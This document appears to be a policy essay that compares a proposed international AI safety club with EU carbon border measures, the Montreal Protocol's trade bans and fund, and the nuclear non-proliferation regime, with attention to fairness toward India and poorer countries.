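India obtained more when it concluded trade talks with the EU in January 2026. The EU did not exempt Indian steel from its carbon charge on imports, but it promised India any flexibility in the charge that another country receives, and technical work on recognising Indian carbon prices and inspectors. It also planned €500 million over two years to help India cut emissions.

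The United States, which was threatening tariffs, had won concessions from the EU before India did. In August 2025 the EU agreed to work on further flexibility in the carbon charge for smaller American companies. It also promised to address American producers' concerns about the deforestation law and accepted that production in the United States posed a negligible risk to the world's forests.

The EU has conceded less to the poorest countries. The law on the carbon charge mentions technical and financial help for them, but it does not exempt them or set aside any of the revenue for them. They sell Europe so little steel and cement that an exemption would hardly have weakened the law. This pattern suggests that bargaining power explains the EU's concessions better than need does.

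### Carbon can be measured and AI safety mostly cannot

An exemption like the EU's 50-tonne one would work well for AI because a few developers train nearly all frontier models. A club could exempt almost every company in the developing world and still cover nearly all of the danger. It could also follow the shrimp rulings by giving every state the same time to adapt, the same help, written reasons for its decisions and a right to appeal, all without lowering its standard.

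The main difference between environmental and AI safety conditions is measurement. Engineers can calculate a steel mill's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel and ore it uses, and they can count how many turtles escape from a net. Two countries can therefore use different methods to achieve the same result, and an outsider can check that both achieved it. AI safety has no comparable measure. Training compute indicates how large a model is, but a small model with poor safeguards may be more dangerous than a large one with good safeguards. Tests can show that a model is able to do something harmful, but they can rarely prove that it won't.

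This makes "comparable in effectiveness" very hard to apply. If Brazil wrote an AI law unlike Europe's, nobody could show with any precision that it protected people equally well. The certifying body would be tempted to ask for the same agencies and procedures as its own, as the United States mistakenly did in 1996. Otherwise it would have to rely on its own judgement, which a country that failed certification could not prove wrong.

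A club could reduce the problem by starting with duties inspectors can check, such as counting advanced chips, guarding data centres, reporting serious incidents and refusing to host unlicensed training. These duties aren't enough to ensure safety, but a government can know in advance whether it meets them.

Supply chains would be harder to police for AI use than for palm oil. A satellite can show whether someone cleared a forest after 2020, but no one can reliably tell from a finished design or a line of code which model helped produce it. A ban on goods made with uncertified AI would therefore depend almost entirely on paperwork. Large companies could supply it, but a small exporter in Dhaka whose accountant and freight agent each use whatever model is cheapest that month probably could not.

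A steel mill can pay for its emissions and keep trading, because someone else can cut a tonne elsewhere and leave the atmosphere no worse off. Payment can't make up for a model that helps start a pandemic, so outright refusal is easier to defend for frontier AI than for steel. But a country that narrowly misses certification could then lose the whole market, whereas a mill that narrowly misses the standard pays only slightly more. A safety club that can't scale its penalty to the shortfall therefore has more reason than the EU had to give warnings and time for repairs before it excludes a country.

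## Trade restrictions in the ozone and nuclear treaties

The EU and the United States each set their environmental conditions alone, whereas an AI safety club would have many members. Two treaties already require their members to restrict trade with outsiders. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, and diplomats often call it the most successful environmental treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and Indian officials have compared it to apartheid. Nearly every state belongs to both, so the number of members can't explain why their reputations differ.

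### The ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Manufacturers put these chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut, and later to end, the production and use of CFCs and similar substances.

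A country outside the treaty could have gained from everyone else's restraint by making cheap CFCs for export. Members therefore had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. The treaty also provided for a ban on imports of products containing these chemicals. Duncan Brack, in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996), reports that the negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of the restrictions. Some mainly wanted more countries to join, while others wanted to stop manufacturers from moving to places without limits, a concern similar to Belfield's about compute havens.

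Under the current text of the ozone treaty, in Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, a country outside the treaty can keep trading if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and applies the trade bans itself. This is a respectable precedent for Trager and colleagues' plan, under which a state might have to adopt the club's trade bans to get a certificate. But in the ozone treaty all the members, including the poor ones, judge whether the outsider qualifies.

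Second, the ozone treaty's members had to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided that such a ban was not feasible. An AI safety club would be attempting a similar ban if it excluded goods with uncertified AI in their supply chains.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year got ten extra years to comply. After several revisions, rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

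The original 1987 text, which the Ozone Secretariat also publishes, was less even-handed. It prohibited only developing members from exporting to non-members after 1992. Rich members could still do so, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption. In 1990 governments extended the ban to every member.

### Why India and China held out

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88% of its CFCs, according to Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. India and China had more than a third of the world's people and used very little, but both were building up their industries. Even with the treaty's delayed limits for developing countries, growth in India, China, Indonesia and Brazil could have doubled world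 CFC production. India and China refused to join unless rich countries paid the extra costs of complying.

China mostly wanted to keep its export industries competitive. India also feared what Pfluger calls "green imperialism". Foreign companies held the patents on the substitute chemicals, some of which India would have to give up within decades. Indian officials feared that India would become dependent on chemicals it could not make. Many Indian environmental scientists also preferred to spend their limited resources on local pollution, much as African governments now put fraud and disinformation ahead of catastrophic AI risk.

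The two sides settled in London in June 1990. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records a developing-country delegate's complaint that rich governments passed laws against exporting harmful technology but said they could not guarantee the transfer of harmless technology. Margaret Thatcher offered at least $9 million from Britain over three years, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The whole fund was set at $160 million for the first three years, rising to up to $240 million if India and China joined.

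The Multilateral Fund pays the "incremental costs" of complying with the ozone treaty, meaning the costs a country would not otherwise have had. If a refrigerator factory in Pune would have spent $1 million on new equipment anyway, and equipment for an ozone-safe coolant costs $1.4 million, the fund would cover the extra $400,000.

India's representative said in London that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries but that the new text addressed many of their concerns. In August 1990 the environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told parliament that joining would cost the government nothing, although manufacturers and users might face some costs. She said the conference had "largely accepted" India's position, according to Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1990). China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

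Pfluger concludes that money and technology mattered most to India and China, with the threat of trade sanctions adding to the pressure. The timing supports this, since both countries had known about the trade ban since 1987 and stayed out until they had secured the fund. The evidence is imperfect because the import ban had only just begun when they changed their minds, and the export ban was still more than two years away. But in terms of the earlier calculation with invented numbers, the fund probably turned joining from a loss into a gain for India.

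### The fund's committee and its results

The committee that runs the fund has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries. A decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can dominate, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* explains. The first committee included Ghana, Jordan and Malaysia as well as the United States and Japan.

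The London meeting also gave developing countries more power over the limits. Members can tighten the limits on a chemical already under the treaty by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds even those who voted against it. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, notes that the two-thirds majority originally had to represent at least half of all consumption, which favoured the largest users. Since 1990 it has instead had to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. If an AI safety club copied this rule, the United States and its allies could not lower a computing threshold without persuading most of the poorer members.

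The treaty had about 60 members when governments met in London and 170 by 1999. It now has 198. By November 2026, its members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* lists 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, with about $4.5 billion in funding approved since 1991. That is 1.5 times the $3 billion that, by the earlier estimate, would give developing countries meaningful access to computing for AI. In November 2026, governments agreed on another $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

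The fund was less successful at reducing dependence on foreign suppliers. In London, governments promised only to take every practicable step to make the new technology available on fair terms. Foreign companies often did not want to sell their trade secrets. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, an Indian assessment, called technology transfer largely a "non-starter".

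India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money* gives the example of an institute in Hyderabad that had developed its own process for making a substitute coolant and asked for $2.8 million. The fund's officials put the request off because the project would create a new plant instead of replacing an old one. The article objects that the fund would pay India to buy technology from multinationals but not to develop its own. The officials were following a rule, but the result was close to what India had feared in 1990. An AI fund could repeat this mistake if it paid only for subscriptions to American models and refused to support a laboratory in Chennai or Nairobi.

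### Two classes of state in the nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. A state cannot move from one group to the other, however responsibly it behaves.

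The non-nuclear members got two main promises in return. They may use nuclear energy peacefully, with help from countries that have the technology, and the nuclear powers must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Lloyd Axworthy, then Canada's foreign minister, regarded disarmament as half of the treaty's basic bargain, according to a 2000 Carnegie Endowment commentary. The disarmament promise has no deadline. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads today, down from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but all five powers are modernising their arsenals and China is expanding its own.

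Developing countries took part in negotiating the nuclear treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text, but Brazil, Ethiopia, India, Mexico and Nigeria sat on the committee that discussed it, and Mexico helped strengthen the promises on technology and disarmament. India later refused to sign the treaty.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may export nuclear material and equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if inspectors can check how the buyer uses them. India's test of a nuclear device in 1974 showed how weak earlier safeguards had been. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the heavy water, both for peaceful purposes. In 1975, seven supplier governments, none from a developing country, began meeting in London to agree on stricter export rules.

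The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which is not part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, now has 48 members, including Brazil, Mexico and South Africa. It decides by consensus, and countries that only buy nuclear technology have no vote. In 1992 its members agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear state unless inspectors had access to all of that state's nuclear material. India kept its military sites closed, so it could buy very little.

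### India's charge and the 2008 waiver

Indian officials have called these arrangements a form of apartheid since the late 1960s, according to the American scholar George Perkovich in the Nautilus Institute's *Think Again*. The best-known version of this charge is Jaswant Singh's *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), which defended India's tests of five more devices in May 1998. Singh, then an adviser to India's prime minister, wrote that the nuclear powers kept their own weapons and protected their allies with them, while Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. If deterrence works in the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?"

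He objected particularly to the 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely, which in his view made the division permanent. He also complained that the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests could not take effect until India and 43 other states joined, even though India had already refused.

Singh was right that the treaty gives states unequal rights, and his question about deterrence is hard for a nuclear power to answer. But his argument could justify nuclear weapons for almost any country with a dangerous neighbour. Pakistan tested its own within three weeks of India's first tests in 1998, so India had gained equality with China but now faced a nuclear-armed rival that felt freer to threaten it. An unfair rule can still protect people, because everyone may be worse off if all have an equal right to something dangerous.

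In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 rule. India promised to separate its civilian sites from its military ones, let inspectors into the civilian sites and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. The United States, which wanted India as a partner in Asia and a customer for reactors, had lobbied hard for the waiver. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted until the last days.

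Critics saw the waiver as proof that power decides who must obey the rules. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and did not get it. Supporters reply that India had not passed nuclear technology to other countries, whereas the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. That difference is serious, but the suppliers never published a general standard that another outsider could try to meet, so the critics are largely right about the procedure.

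India later applied to join the group, and China has blocked its application. India's government had called the system apartheid but evidently preferred to enter it once the terms improved. Its decision to join Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on chips and minerals, follows a similar pattern.

### What weaker states gain from the nuclear treaty

The nuclear treaty can be defended without claiming that it is fair. Ireland, a small country without nuclear weapons, proposed limits on their spread at the United Nations in 1958. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fighting Proliferation* argues that Ireland's original reasoning still holds. With fewer nuclear powers, a war is less likely to start by accident, or because a small state draws larger ones into its quarrel. On this argument, everyone benefits from the limits, so they are worth having even if the safeguards discriminate.

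The Arms Control Association's *South Asia and the Future of Nuclear Nonproliferation* adds that nuclear weapons are harder to keep from terrorists and criminals when more states have them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty isn't the only reason, since American protection persuaded some allies not to build bombs, and others found them too expensive. Still, Argentina and Brazil gave up suspicious programmes and now inspect each other's sites, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991.

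A country such as Zambia or Uruguay is therefore probably safer with the treaty than without it, mainly because other non-nuclear states, particularly its neighbours, keep their promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. An AI safety club would offer much less of this kind of protection, since most of the safety it provided would come from restraint by the United States and China. The nuclear treaty has worked least well at restraining its most powerful members.

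### Which treaty an AI safety club would resemble

The table compares the treaties with the AI proposals described earlier.

| | Ozone treaty | Nuclear treaty | AI safety clubs as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Tighter limits need a majority of both rich and developing members | Five powers have permanent privileges, and suppliers set export rules among themselves | Frontier states usually have the most influence |
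| Money | A fund pays developing countries' extra costs | Some technical aid, but no comparable fund | Promises to share benefits, mostly without amounts |
| Equal duties | The same chemicals end everywhere, in rich countries first | Five states may keep their weapons, and the others may not acquire any | Certified states regulate their own developers, but few proposals limit the leaders' progress |
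| Substitutes | Other chemicals do the same job | Civilian nuclear power, under inspection | Approved models and chips, without a guaranteed supply |

On most of these points, a club on the terms now under discussion would be closer to the nuclear treaty, which Belfield also chose as the model for his chip agreement. The most important difference is probably whether all countries have the same duties. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and rich countries then had to give up CFCs 14 years before India did. American and Chinese companies are still building more powerful AI models. If Washington now asked India to limit its AI, that would be like asking India to give up CFCs while American factories made more of them every year.

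The proposals are better than current practice in this respect. Trager and colleagues want the leading states to regulate their own companies first, and Scher and colleagues' draft would stop the largest training runs in the United States and China. That draft resembles the ozone treaty in imposing equal duties, but its two-member council gives other countries even less say than the nuclear treaty does. A club could also pair strict limits on the leading states with a committee like the Multilateral Fund's.

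Rich governments may be reluctant to create another fund like this one. The Ozone Secretariat reports that one major potential donor supported it in London on condition that nobody treat it as a precedent for other negotiations.

### From Atoms for Peace to AI

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear technology share its peaceful uses through an international agency, an offer known as Atoms for Peace. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay by Zeeshan Ahmad in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, describes American offers of AI as the same bargain. Citing decades of American sanctions on Pakistan, Ahmad argues that the United States leased its nuclear knowledge rather than truly sharing it, "with the lessor retaining the right of eviction". In his view, a country that builds its "sovereign" AI on American chips and models will be in the same position.

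Ahmad's better evidence is that American chip policy is unpredictable. The United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them again within months in exchange for a share of the revenue. A government that lifts a restriction for money will find it hard to convince others that the restriction was about safety. Ahmad also points out that no university or health system can plan around rules that one department can rewrite with a memo.

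The nuclear history is less one-sided than he suggests. Pakistan was secretly building a bomb during much of the period when it faced sanctions, so the United States had a real reason to impose them. Atoms for Peace also failed at first because suppliers trusted buyers too much. Canada and the United States helped India with a reactor, relying on a promise, and India used it to make a bomb. Suppliers can safely share more when they can check what buyers do, and buyers also benefit from inspections if these protect them from a sudden cut-off.

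The US order of June 2026 that took two Anthropic models offline gave foreign users no such protection. Later that month, India said Washington had pledged that Indian access to AI would continue, according to *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026). The pledge may be quite valuable to India, but like the 2008 waiver, it covers only one important country, and Bangladesh could not rely on it.

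### Where both comparisons break down

DeSombre shows that governments had neither clear science nor cheap substitutes in 1987, though people often credit the ozone treaty's success to both. Scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica but had not yet settled what caused it. DuPont, the leading manufacturer, had stopped looking for new substitutes around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when regulation looked likely. An industry group said that year that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future.

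Under the Montreal Protocol, a company that found a substitute for CFCs could sell it to customers who had no legal alternative. The first competitively priced substitutes appeared in 1988, though many later ones cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. Safety conditions might similarly create a market for safer AI models and better tests, so uncertainty about the dangers of AI is not a sufficient reason to dismiss a treaty.

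However, a new coolant only had to keep food cold without harming the ozone layer, and chemists could test for both. Nobody yet knows how to build a frontier model that is reliably safe and as capable as other frontier models. Ozone science also improved quickly, and by the London meeting governments generally agreed that recent data left no doubt about the danger. India and China accepted the problem and were bargaining over who should pay to address it. Governments do not agree to the same extent about catastrophic risk from AI.

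Poorer countries also want AI far more than they wanted CFCs. India could still have refrigerators without CFCs, but without AI it would have to forgo the translation, medical advice and software it hopes AI will provide. Analysts told CNA (*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*, 2026) that wider use of AI and its consequences were a more immediate concern for India than the threat from increasingly powerful systems. The closest equivalent to a substitute coolant would be a dependable supply of approved models, which a country might assemble from several sources. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) argues that most nations cannot achieve complete independence but need not depend on the United States or China.

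The nuclear comparison has a related weakness. A country that renounces nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power, and inspectors can tell the two apart fairly well, because most power stations run on uranium enriched to about 5% and weapons usually need about 90%. But the same AI model may help a doctor in Dhaka design a treatment and someone else design a pathogen, so a ban on the dangerous use can easily block the useful one too.

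AI chips are also harder to replace than most nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies. This makes a chip agreement easier to enforce than the nuclear rules, and countries would lose more by refusing it. An agreement on models would be harder to enforce and easier to refuse, because anyone can copy an open-weight model, unlike uranium.

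The last difference is bargaining power. Rich countries paid India and China because those two could have undone everyone else's cuts. An AI safety club might need India for its market and data centres, but it could manage without Zambia. Zambia could hardly have wrecked the ozone treaty either, but it benefited from the fund because the rules covered developing countries in general. Countries that used small amounts of the chemicals have received about $350 million. India's bargaining in London therefore helped many other countries, unlike the waiver it obtained in 2008, which helped only India. If India can improve the terms of an AI agreement, poorer countries would gain much more from a fund or a right of access open to every member than from another exemption for India.
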